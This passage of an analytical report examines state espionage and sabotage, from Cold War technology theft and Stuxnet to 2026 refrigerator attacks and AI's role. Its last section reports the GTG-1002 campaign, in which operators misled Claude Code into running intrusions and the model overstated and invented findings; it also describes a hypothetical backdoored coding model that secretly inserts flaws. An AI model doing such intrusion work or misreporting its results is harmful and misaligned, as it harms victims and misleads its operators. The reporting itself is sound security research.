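Google found "multiple" victims in the United States and Canada but did not name them or say how many there were. The group's targets ranged from leading hospitals and universities to military health institutions, with combined research budgets in the billions of dollars. Google discovered the group in late 2025, disabled the mailbox and told the victims. Whitsell told CyberScoop (*Google exposes China espionage group that's been lurking in networks undetected*) that the known victims "likely represent only a fraction of a larger campaign" and that the group would remain active. Ticong (2026) reports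 in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that by September 2026 Google suspected the group of running AI models inside cloud systems it had breached.

### Why the median fell

The best-known statistic on intrusions, the median dwell time in Mandiant's cases, looks more encouraging than this record. It was 416 days in 2011 and 229 in 2013, according to SecurityWeek. Mandiant put it at 146 days in 2015, 10 in 2023 and 11 in 2024, before it rose slightly to 14 in 2025.

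Part of the fall in median dwell time comes from a change in the kind of crime. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand payment, so they have to make themselves known. In 2025 attackers revealed the intrusion themselves in 44 percent of ransomware cases, compared with 14 percent of all cases. They also tend to be the quickest source of discovery. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives a median dwell time for 2024 of 5 days when the attacker announced the intrusion, 10 when the victim found it and 26 when an outsider did. More ransomware cases therefore lower the overall median, even if no spy is caught any sooner.

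Ransomware cannot explain everything, because it made up only 13 percent of Mandiant's cases in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). The median also doesn't show how long the longest cases last. If 16 of every 100 intrusions were espionage lasting four months each, and most of the other 84 ended within weeks, the spies could double their stay to eight months without changing the median, because the middle case would still be one of the 84. The median does change when the mix of cases changes, and Mandiant attributes most of the latest rise to the number of spies and North Korean IT workers in its caseload. Both groups typically stayed hidden equally long.

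Some of the improvement is real, though. In 2025, 52 percent of victims found the intrusion themselves, compared with 6 percent in 2011. Outsiders told another 34 percent, down from 43 percent the year before. Intruders had been on the network for a median of 9 days when victims found them and 25 days when outsiders told the victims, according to Help Net Security. These figures combine crime and espionage, and a company that quickly finds a careless criminal may still have a more careful spy on its network.

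All the figures here come from clients of firms that sell detection and investigation, so they leave out small suppliers that cannot afford Mandiant and companies that never noticed an intrusion. Security firms have a commercial reason to stress how well intruders hide, and Google's account of UNC6508 recommends Google's own security products. But Mandiant also publishes the falling median, which does not help its sales. Its measurements of known cases deserve more trust than its suggestions about how many victims have not been found. American and British firms linked all four campaigns to China, and few Chinese or Russian companies would hire those firms after a break-in, so intrusions by Western intelligence services would rarely appear in this record.

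### Where detection fails, and what happens if intrusions multiply

As far as the published accounts show, people carried out these four campaigns with ordinary software. Kutscher does not consider even the breaches of 2025 a direct result of AI, and he attributes the vast majority to human and systemic failures. The weak points are therefore old, but a large rise in the number of intrusions would not affect them all in the same way.

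Companies' intruder-detection software runs on laptops and servers but not on most routers, remote-access gateways or machines that host virtual servers, so more intrusions on those devices would not produce more alarms. Many companies also lack a complete list of these devices. Kutscher adds that the devices have little storage, so investigators often find nothing to examine afterwards. The BRICKSTORM intruders preferred to stay on these devices.

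Sometimes the evidence exists but is later lost. In many BRICKSTORM cases, the logs that might have shown how the intruders got in had expired before anyone looked. Google also could not confirm how UNC6508 got into the first server it compromised. APT1 deleted the archives it had made for copying data out, and victims' everyday work then overwrote what was left. Mandiant warns that a company without this evidence may have to assume the worst and disclose it. At present, such a company can often at least guess that one group was responsible. If three groups had been inside during the same year, it might find all three and still not know which one took its designs, or for whom.

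Valid accounts create a different difficulty, because an intruder who logs in with an employee's password looks like the employee. Both the BRICKSTORM group and UNC6508 worked this way. Defenders then have to judge whether an employee's behaviour is odd, and employees often behave oddly for innocent reasons. If software like Google's, which handles six million events a day, wrongly flagged one event in 100,000, staff would face 60 false alarms a day. Ten times as many real intrusions would add few alarms to that total, and each alarm would be somewhat more likely to be genuine, which could slightly help the defender. But every successful intrusion also gives attackers more passwords to use. UNC6508 reached the administrator's account because someone had used the same credentials on two systems.

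People still have to investigate the alarms. Yoder and colleagues' minimum checklist for companies looking for BRICKSTORM has ten steps, from listing every device to working out who has been reading senior staff's email. Lists of known warning signs are little help, because the intruders did not reuse internet domains or copies of their software from one victim to the next. Staff have to look for suspicious patterns instead, which takes experience. Mandiant spent more than 500,000 hours on investigations in 2025, up from more than 450,000 in 2024, a rise of roughly a tenth. If intrusions tripled while skilled hours grew at that pace, most victims would wait or get a hurried inspection. Some would secure their networks without investigating their losses, as some APT1 victims did. Security teams are also using AI, which could let them do more in those hours, but they cannot analyse records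 that no longer exist.

Warnings from outsiders should hold up best if intrusions increase, because one discovery can expose many victims. Google identified victims of UNC6508 by the custom software used against all of them. This works only while intruders reuse tools across targets, which they do partly because skilled people need time to build new ones. The BRICKSTORM group had already stopped reusing much of its equipment. If writing new software for each victim took little time or skill, outsiders would have fewer shared tools to link victims. Companies without their own security staff would lose the most, because they have nobody else to tell them about an intrusion.

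## Whether stolen knowledge gets used

Investigators can often tell what an intruder copied, but they rarely learn what happened to it afterwards. A state gains nothing from stolen material until its people have sorted and understood it and then used it, and those two steps are the least documented part of the public record on present-day espionage. The Cold War record is much better, because a KGB officer gave France thousands of his service's documents and an East German intelligence database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall.

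### The Soviet list of requests

The fullest account of the Soviet system is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). It names no author, but Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, told one recipient in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that "you may find the graphics and style familiar".

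Soviet collection began with written requests from weapons designers in twelve defence industries for particular Western documents or machines. The Military Industrial Commission (VPK) listed the requests, set aside money for them and divided them among the KGB, military intelligence, other Soviet bodies and the East European services. One request from the mid-1970s was for technical documents on IBM's 370 computer, which Soviet engineers used as the model for their own. Another, for research papers on American missile defence, had a budget of more than 200,000 roubles. The commission set aside about half a billion roubles a year for such purchases, with the buying power of roughly $1.4 billion in 1980.

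In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and collectors met about a third of them, wholly or in part. They brought back about 100,000 documents and 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware each year. Military research projects used about half of the hardware but only about 20 percent of the documents. The Pentagon's account does not explain why the other documents went unused. Some were presumably duplicates or of no interest, and others may have sat unread.

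Virtually all Soviet military projects, more than 5,000 a year, benefited from Western material. Most reached a higher technical standard than they otherwise would have, and more than a thousand skipped or shortened a stage of research. Only a few hundred a year were started or redirected because of the Western material.

One of the most successful Soviet thefts was of documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter. The Soviets estimated that the documents saved their engineers about five years and $55 million of research. The Pentagon acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate such savings. The thefts gave the Soviet Union better weapons, but apparently not much sooner, since the Pentagon found that the basic time needed to field a new weapon had stayed about the same.

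The Pentagon judged that the Soviet Union was strong in basic research but weak in the engineering needed to mass-produce advanced devices. Soviet engineers successfully copied simple chips such as Intel's 8080A processor, and even included the American part number in their own. The Pentagon expected copying to become harder, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they fitted together and master each manufacturing step.

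The first documentary proof of the Soviet programme had reached the West in 1981 from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer whose job was to evaluate the stolen material. He passed 4,000 documents to French intelligence, which called him Farewell. Gus Weiss, who worked on the case at the White House, reports in *The Farewell Dossier* that the documents named more than 200 officers of the KGB's technology-collecting branch. He says the branch had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requests. This can be consistent with the Pentagon's figure of one-third a year, because collectors went on pursuing unmet requests. If they met a third of what remained each year, they would have met about 70 percent after three years.

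According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East*, a French official who studied Vetrov's papers concluded that Soviet spies got their information largely from open sources.

Accounts conflict on whether the Soviet Union caught up with the West. The Pentagon thought it had narrowed the Western lead in nearly every key technology, particularly microelectronics. Weiss says that Soviet computing and microelectronics were more than ten years behind in the early 1970s, and he cites a 1994 account in which Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, put the lag at 15 years. The Pentagon was arguing for stronger protection of Western technology, so it had a reason to describe the losses as serious, while Sagdeev did not. But even a widening gap would not prove that the thefts were useless, because without them it might have widened faster.

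### What East Germany gained

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, estimated what would have happened in East Germany without the thefts. They used the database in which the Stasi, the country's Ministry for State Security, logged scientific and technical information from its informants in the West. Evaluators recorded when each item arrived, who had sent it and a few keywords describing it. The database lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Half the informants sent four items or fewer, while one man at the East German embassy in Washington sent 5,344.

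Their 2017 working paper explains the method. Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 commonest keywords and assigned as many as they could to 16 industries, so that an item tagged "microcomputer" counted towards electronics. This placed 151,627 items in at least one industry. They then measured each industry's total factor productivity, which is the output that the amounts of labour and capital cannot account for, in both Germanies. Their main equation is, in words:

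*Change in the productivity gap over the next three years = ρ × (items received in the past three years ÷ East German output) + η × (West German lead in patents relative to output) − θ × (present gap) + industry effect + year effect + error*

The gap is the logarithm of West German productivity minus the logarithm of East German productivity. The industry effect removes each industry's usual trend and the year effect removes shocks common to all industries, so ρ shows whether an industry did better than usual after an unusually large delivery of stolen information. The working paper estimated ρ at −0.049, so an increase of one standard deviation, or 1.4 items per million euros of output, narrowed the gap by about 0.07, roughly 7 percent.

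The published article concludes that without espionage the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes the same effect as a productivity gain of about 15 percent, and puts the return at roughly 10 billion euros a year. Even with espionage, East German productivity in 1989 was only about 35 percent of the West German level on the working paper's figures, and a 13.3 percent cut would have left it at about 30 percent. The working paper's estimate of the effect was less than half as large as the published one, so the size depends a good deal on the method.

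The estimate could be too low or too high. When West German firms invented more, there was more to steal, but the gap also widened, which would hide some of the benefit of theft. The Stasi may also have sent informants into industries that East Germany was about to improve anyway, in which case the estimate would include improvements that theft did not cause. Glitz and Meyersson tried to address this by using only the variation from informants already active in 1970, whom the Stasi could not have placed in response to later plans. They also used the departure of productive informants, many of whom had probably retired or lost their jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than the main one, though the differences were not statistically significant.

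Stasi deliveries generally did not predict productivity in 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the information. The study is among the best available evidence on the use of stolen secrets, but it covers one country and 16 industries and depends on reconstructed East German statistics.

A small number of stolen items produced most of the benefit. Stasi evaluators rated only 2.8 percent of graded items "very valuable", and those items had by far the largest estimated effect. The grades are an imperfect guide, though, because items graded as low in value also seemed to help more than average ones. Theft helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level, and where engineers who could nearly make a product themselves knew how to use stolen designs. In the quarter of cases where East Germany was furthest behind, the working paper found no statistically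 significant benefit.

East German electronics received the most stolen information and still fell further behind. West Germany's lead grew from 376 percent in 1972 to 416 percent in 1989, and the working paper estimates that it would have reached 562 percent without espionage. The computer maker Robotron copied IBM's 360 and by 1973 was building 80 to 100 computers a year. Later the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered them in 1988. According to OODA Loop, Kristie Macrakis, a historian of the Stasi, told a reporter that espionage "hit a wall" with this project.

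Espionage also displaced domestic research. Industries that received more stolen information later filed fewer East German patents, and Macrakis argues that the secrecy surrounding stolen material damaged East German science. Meyersson, quoted by OODA Loop, calls espionage "a way to keep up" rather than a way to lead.

### Why drawings are not enough

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying weapons has become much harder since the early twentieth century, because weapons are now so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. Many scholars of international relations had assumed that poorer states have an advantage because they can use research that others have paid for. Imperial Germany soon built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but China was struggling to match American stealth fighters when they wrote.

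Stolen knowledge is hard to use partly because it leaves out tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and have not written down. A technician may know from the look of a casting that the furnace ran too cool, and no stolen file will contain that judgement. For a modern weapon, this knowledge is spread among thousands of specialists in many companies. Small errors also matter more than they used to. In War on the Rocks' *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, the Gillis write that extremely minor imperfections can make a whole system fail. The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019) notes that a state needs an industrial base of suppliers, machine tools and test facilities as well as the design.

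Jet engines have become much harder to copy. After the Second World War the Soviet Union copied the Rolls-Royce Nene and used the copy to power the MiG-15 fighter. The turbine blades of a modern fighter engine work in gas hotter than the melting point of their alloy, so makers have to cast each blade with tiny cooling channels and almost no flaws. China had Russian fighter engines to study for years, yet its J-20 stealth fighter first flew in 2011 with imported Russian engines. It took China about a decade more to put its own engines into J-20s in service. Copying was slow but not impossible, and the Gillis' 2019 article now understates what China can do.

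Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh challenged the Gillis' argument in an exchange of letters, *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019), in which the Gillis also responded. A stealth fighter is among the hardest things in the world to copy, so the difficulty of copying one is weak evidence about paint, seeds or software. A state can also gain from a copy that falls short of the original. The Soviet fighter radars that drew on F-18 documents could be worse than the American radar and still be better than the ones they replaced.

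Theft also clearly helped in several other cases. Weiss credits atomic spies with an important Soviet success, and the Soviet Union copied the American B-29 bomber. In all these cases the thief had capable engineers and a large industry ready to use the material. States can also acquire tacit knowledge by recruiting the people who have it. An engineer who changes sides brings experience that a hacker cannot steal, along with any files she takes. Early American industrial spies searched Britain for skilled workers as well as machines.

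A rise in Chinese patents is weak evidence of theft, because firms can also learn from their rivals legally. *U.S.-China Innovation Competition*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that after Chinese readers gained better access to American companies' public filings, Chinese firms patented more in the same fields and the American firms cut research.

### What victims lose, and who gains it

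The best-known estimate of total losses comes from the IP Commission, a private American body that studies intellectual property theft. Its 2017 update put the annual cost to the United States at between $225 billion and $600 billion. Its first report, in 2013, placed losses in the hundreds of billions and "at least in the range of" American exports to Asia, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *U.S. Intellectual Property and China* (2013). The comparison with exports conveys scale but does not measure losses.

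The Commission's 2017 total combines counterfeit goods, pirated software and stolen trade secrets. China IPR's *The 600 Billion Dollar China IP Echo Chamber* (2019) traces the largest part to create.org, which had put the cost of trade secret theft at between 1 and 3 percent of American GDP. With GDP at $18 trillion, that is $180 billion to $540 billion, or 80 to 90 percent of the total. Create.org based its estimate on research spending and the size of other illicit activities, such as tax evasion and drug trafficking, and assumed that trade secret theft was on a similar scale, rather than counting thefts.

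In The Money Illusion's *How costly is Chinese IP theft?*, the economist Scott Sumner objects that the Commission also discusses deals in which China lets a company invest if it shares technology, which he does not regard as theft. Glitz and Meyersson's working paper cites an FBI estimate that industrial espionage costs the United States about $19 billion a year. Estimates of similar losses differ by a factor of nearly 30, so a government cannot use any of them to determine whether the problem is growing.

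*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) examines 164 publicly documented espionage attempts against companies, most of them American, and compares the targets with other firms in the same industries. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending were about 40 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. The 38 failed attempts had no such effect, which counts against the idea that thieves tend to pick companies already heading for decline. The difference between successful and failed attempts was statistically clear for revenue but not for research spending.

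American exports in the targeted industries fell by 40 percent over ten years, but Kao and Tadepalli found no offsetting rise in Chinese exports. They caution that Chinese exports rose even where theft had failed, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, and that a stolen process might help a Chinese firm replace imports at home without exporting more. They also studied only thefts that someone detected and made public, probably including many of the most damaging. So multiplying the 40 percent by a guess at the number of hidden thefts would produce another unreliable total.

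A thief can hurt a victim without mastering any technology. An employee of the American company Orbit Irrigation gave its pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor, which used it to undercut Orbit. Such information takes little engineering to use and is out of date within months, so reading it quickly matters more than it does for stolen jet engine designs.

### If agents could read and explain the material

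If an intelligence service could give everything it stole to AI agents that read it, translated it and explained it to engineers, it would sort the material much faster. Thieves of drone technology used AI this way in the one documented instance. From 1988 the Stasi often graded items separately from logging them, and those grades typically came about four months after the items arrived. An agent could do a first reading the same day and find the few valuable items among thousands. Agents could have recovered a lot of value from the 80 percent of documents that Soviet researchers ignored if the researchers had lacked time to read them, but not if most of those documents were useless.

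An explanation would also help engineers who are close to the technology but missing a few steps. East Germany gained most from stolen knowledge in industries where engineers were already this close. Agents might extend that benefit to somewhat weaker industries by answering engineers' questions in their own language and using published science to fill gaps in a stolen design.

Tacit knowledge would be a tougher obstacle, though possibly less of one than the Gillis' argument implies. A company's emails, fault reports and failed tests contain traces of what its staff learned by trial and error. Human analysts seldom have time to piece these together across millions of messages, but agents might. If so, bulk theft of correspondence would become more valuable. Engineers using the stolen knowledge would still need furnaces, suppliers and months of testing, and an agent's mistaken explanation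 could waste some of those months.

Agents would therefore make the biggest difference to products that need little physical manufacturing. A firm that steals source code can run it on ordinary computers, and an agent that understands the code can adapt it. For engines or advanced chips, reading stolen material faster would mostly shift the delay from analysis to manufacturing.

The long-run effect also depends on what a state does with its own researchers. East Germany's experience suggests that easier theft could draw more money and talent away from original work. But agents that can explain a stolen design can also help engineers develop their own, and a state with enough capable engineers might find this cheaper than stealing, with no risk of exposure.

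## Sabotage by states

A state that commits sabotage doesn't have to absorb stolen technology, which East Germany's chip engineers failed to do, but it faces other difficulties. A saboteur has to cause a particular effect, such as stopping a turbine, at a time that suits the state, whereas a spy can succeed by taking almost anything valuable. A theft can stay secret for years, but customers notice a power cut within seconds, even if nobody yet knows the cause. The victim may also retaliate. One scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) has a state attacker disrupting a region's energy supply "without provoking a full-scale retaliatory response". Real states also seem to worry about retaliation, since most publicly known sabotage involves countries at war or close to it.

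### Stuxnet and what it cost

In June 2010 security researchers found Stuxnet, malicious software that had been damaging centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges there around the start of that year. The failures had looked like ordinary breakdowns, which shows that sabotage can go unnoticed at first. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, later admitted that software had caused problems with a limited number of machines.

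Few specialists doubt that the United States and Israel were responsible. In 2012 the New York Times, citing unnamed officials, described a joint operation, but neither government has acknowledged it and no court has examined the evidence.

Officials told the newspaper that the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Sceptics, including some in the American government, pointed out that Iran's enrichment had soon recovered. Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the attack may even have benefited Iran overall, because it led Iran to protect its plants better.

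Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* concludes that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. At least one other cost model finds that the defender's costs were higher, so the answer depends on which costs the analyst includes. Slayton also estimated that both sides valued success at about a hundred times what they spent. If so, halving the cost would not have changed the decision to attack Natanz. A lower cost could matter a good deal for a target such as a supermarket, which no state would spend years preparing to attack.

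Slayton argues that attackers lose much of their advantage when they target physical infrastructure instead of information. Harvard's Belfer Center, summarising her article, attributes attackers' apparent advantage to their relatively simple goals and to poor management by defenders. Smythe, in *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, criticises American officials for treating spying on a system and degrading it as the same kind of task. Scholars still disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage overall, and this work predates AI agents.

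### Power cuts in Ukraine and an attempt in Poland

In December 2015 hackers left about 225,000 Ukrainian customers without electricity for several hours. A year later they blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security firm Dragos, later concluded that the attackers had tried and failed to cause lasting damage to equipment in 2016. Mandiant reported that hackers cut power in one area in October 2022 while Russian missiles were striking the country. Missiles and drones have since done far more harm to Ukraine's grid than hackers have.

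The United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020 over a series of attacks that included the first two power cuts, and Britain also blamed Russia. The indictment names the officers and their unit, which makes it better evidence than most attributions have, but no defendant has contested it in court, and Russia denies responsibility.

Late in 2025 attackers struck Poland's electricity system but failed to cut off power or heating. *Cyber Threat Overview 2025* (2026), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, calls the attack the first of its kind in an EU member state. Polish officials blamed Russia, but investigators disagreed about which Russian service was involved. The security company ESET pointed to the military intelligence group it blames for the Ukrainian power cuts, while Poland's cyber response team found links to a group that others connect with the FSB,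 Russia's domestic security service. Russia rejects such accusations.

### Volt Typhoon: access without damage

Microsoft and several Western governments exposed a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon in May 2023. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners warned that the group had targeted critical infrastructure networks in the United States and could do the same elsewhere. In February 2024 American agencies reported that it had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. They judged with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war, partly because its targets made little sense for ordinary spying.

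Investigators found the group before it had damaged anything, so the agencies are inferring its intent. Their inference is plausible, since a water utility has few secrets that would interest a foreign state in peacetime. China called the 2023 accusation a "collective disinformation campaign", although the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that American officials had heard a tacit admission from Chinese officials at a private meeting.

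Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in June 2026 that adversaries were "prepositioning today" in technology on which the country depends, according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. In a year, his agency had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers, and had linked about 75 percent of them to states. That total includes all kinds of incident, so it doesn't show how many of the intruders intended to cause damage.

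### Arson and parcels in Europe

Much of the recent sabotage in Europe does not involve hacking. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 3 Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. The Associated Press had documented 145 incidents by December 2025, but its count includes cyberattacks and propaganda, so the two are not directly comparable.

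The strength of the evidence linking sabotage to states varies by incident. A British court sentenced Dylan Earl to 17 years in prison in 2025 for organising an arson attack on an east London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. He had acted for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, and the court saw his messages. Western officials blamed Russian military intelligence for parcels that caught fire at freight depots in Germany and Britain in July 2024. The evidence is weakest for factory fires that officials suspect were sabotage but that may have been accidents. Russia denies running a sabotage campaign.

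Recruits like Earl are cheap and expendable, and a foreign intelligence service can find them through messaging apps. AI could take over some of the correspondence with them, as it could for the headhunters who approach engineers, but a person would still have to carry out the arson.

### The refrigerator attacks of 2026

On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers interfered with commercial refrigerators across France. According to Reuters' *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (2026), they hit 700 sites, mostly supermarkets, and caused at least 15 fires. One supermarket owner estimated the national cost at tens of millions of euros. A second wave in November affected more than 100 establishments around Europe and forced French blood banks to move some of their stock.

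Suspicion first fell on Russia. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official, called it "a reasonable first suspect", and the Kremlin dismissed the idea as ridiculous, according to Kitson's *Russia denies involvement in cyberattacks on European supermarkets* (2026). Three days later France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. French agencies had linked the unit to the digital infrastructure behind the October attacks, matched the intrusions to the unit's earlier work and found traces of Farsi. The infrastructure link is the most useful evidence, since an attacker can plant words in a foreign language. Iran "categorically rejects" the accusation, according to The Brussels Times' *Iran deems French cyberattack accusations baseless* (2026). France summoned the Iranian ambassador and threatened further EU sanctions.

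Iran had been at war with the United States since February, so it may have had less to fear from retaliation than a country at peace. Saher Naumaan of the security company Proofpoint told Reuters that the attacks reflected "how exposed these systems are" more than Iran's skill.

The accused state does not appear to have wanted a commercial advantage for its own firms in any of these cases. The public record contains good evidence that states sabotage enemies, but only very weak evidence that they sabotage competitors.

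### What is documented about AI

No public source confirms a case in which an AI agent carried out industrial sabotage for a state. The refrigerator attacks are the closest candidate, but the evidence that AI was involved is weak. In early November, the Axios reporter Sabin (2026), in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare*, found no clear evidence of AI or automation. An Israeli investigator told NPR that AI appeared to be helping Iranian hackers understand refrigeration equipment quickly. But by December the security firm Recorded Future still had not determined whether AI had played any part (Sabin 2026, *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*). The firm thinks an Iranian group is probably behind the attacks, directly or through an affiliate, and found signs that the group was building AI models into its operations.

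Preparation for sabotage is better documented than sabotage itself. In August 2026 five American agencies warned that hackers were using AI-written code against the controllers that run machinery in factories and utilities. The warning, NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), names no country and reports no damage. The agencies judged that the hackers were likely preparing to disrupt operations later. They also wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time this work takes, but gave no measurements.

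Claroty, which sells industrial security, used AI to recreate six months of its own research on refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes for about $6, Sabin reports. The comparison overstates the AI's advantage because Claroty already knew what there was to find. But even if the AI had needed a hundred times as long, the work would have taken about two days instead of six months.

*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) argues that AI strengthens existing kinds of attack on industrial systems rather than creating new ones. The cases so far fit that view. Sean Tufts of Claroty thinks geopolitics is driving the rise in industrial hacking more than AI is, and says of the Iranians that "they've taken the gloves off". But Britain's NCSC forecasts that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical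 infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

### Predictions about sabotaging AI itself

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang predicted that if a rival seemed close to dominance through AI, other states would sabotage its AI projects, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and thought the great powers were already in it.

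No public case confirms this prediction. Stuxnet gives it some support, because states did sabotage a programme they badly feared. But rivals would have to notice the decisive project in time, and a developer with copies of its work at several sites could recover quickly. A state with secret access to an AI developer's network can also copy the model and keep watching, and it would risk losing that access if it broke anything. Sabotage makes more sense for a state that could not use the model it stole, or that believes a few months' delay would be decisive.

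Another worry is that states will tamper with AI models. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe a hypothetical scenario in which Chinese operatives corrupt an American coding model in 2028 so that it secretly adds flaws to the software it writes. Nine months pass before anyone notices, and by then nobody can tell safe code from compromised code. The real incident they cite involved a lone security researcher who tampered with a model's training data and did far less harm. They concede that state sabotage of AI models is unlikely at current capabilities, but expect it once AI becomes central to weapons. In their scenario, Chinese software companies win customers from American ones, so a state could also have a commercial motive for such sabotage.

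### What the saboteur has to know about the site

AI already helps with finding vulnerable equipment, reading its manuals and writing code, which are general skills. But to choose an effect and cause it, a saboteur must know which machine in a particular plant matters, how it normally runs, and how the plant's safety systems and operators will respond. Stuxnet's makers needed to know this in great detail. The attackers in France needed to know much less, because spoiling food is a crude effect and the sites used similar equipment, so what they learned about one applied to many.

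Tests of AI can hide this difference. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems, and three succeeded in about 90 percent of attempts. The strongest open-weight model succeeded in 36 percent. But Frenos gave the models information about their targets and asked only for plans. A real attacker has to collect that information, although public documents supply some of it and AI can piece them together. A plan that looks right can also fail in the plant, as the hackers in Kyiv seem to have discovered.

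Some of the information a saboteur needs usually comes from inside the target, so spying can later serve sabotage. Intruders had been in the Ukrainian power companies' networks for about six months before the 2015 power cut. Volt Typhoon spent more than 300 days inside a small Massachusetts utility's network, where, Dragos reported, it collected data on the grid's layout and operating procedures. Engineering drawings stolen to copy a machine can also show how to damage it. A state that already has the drawings and the access needs little more to carry out sabotage, and it can decide to do so years later, when relations have worsened.

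Agents could give states more of these openings even if the agents never operate any machinery. In October 2026 a China-linked group used AI agents in an espionage campaign that targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries in 11 days, according to the security company CrowdStrike. If agents make it easier to break into organisations, a state will have access to more of them when a crisis comes, including companies it had no plan to harm when it broke in.

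## What AI companies have seen on their own platforms

Security firms such as Mandiant investigate espionage from the victim's side, usually months late, and often have to guess what the intruders used. When a hacker runs an agent on an AI company's servers, the company has a record of the instructions the hacker typed and the commands the agent carried out, sometimes while the operation is still going on. Anthropic and Google, which makes the Gemini models, publish findings from such records, and these are the most direct evidence of spies using agents. But the companies choose what to publish, and outsiders can check very little of it.

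### GTG-1002, the first agent-run campaign on record

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. It had used AI agents to target about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

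The operators had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. One copy of the model split the work into small tasks and handed them to other copies, and the operators misled the model about what the work was for. People chose the targets. The agents then surveyed the targets' systems and looked for weaknesses, and a person approved each break-in. Once inside, the agents collected passwords, worked out which systems each one opened and searched the databases they could reach. At one technology company, they picked out proprietary information and graded it by intelligence value. A person decided what to take and keep. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams to continue the spying.

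Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In a shorter summary published at the same time, the company estimated that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, agents spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, while the person in charge spent 5 to 20 minutes.

Anthropic based the percentage on the number, speed and pattern of requests, so it does not measure the agents' share of the decisions. An agent makes thousands of small requests where a person makes a few considered choices. The database example is more useful because it shows that one operator could direct up to six hours of work in 20 minutes, and the agents worked on several targets at once. The results were less striking than those of APT1's human hackers, who once got into at least 17 new organisations in a month, though nobody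 cut their campaign short.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The same fault could do more harm in the fifth step, because a false password fails at once, while engineers might need weeks to find out that a summary of a stolen process is wrong.

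Several security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont in Britain, objected that Anthropic had published no technical evidence. Investigators normally list the network addresses and traces of software that an intruder left behind, so that other companies can search their own records for them. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else could. Anthropic also did not explain how it knew that the Chinese state was involved, a question that took up much of Mandiant's report on APT1.

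Critics can fairly complain about the missing evidence, but its absence doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong. GTG-1002 mostly used publicly available tools, which leave few distinctive traces, and much of what an AI company knows comes from users' conversations, which it has good reasons not to release. Tentler's doubt about what the models could do now looks mistaken, because several other groups ran agents in much the same way in 2026.

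### The 832 banned accounts

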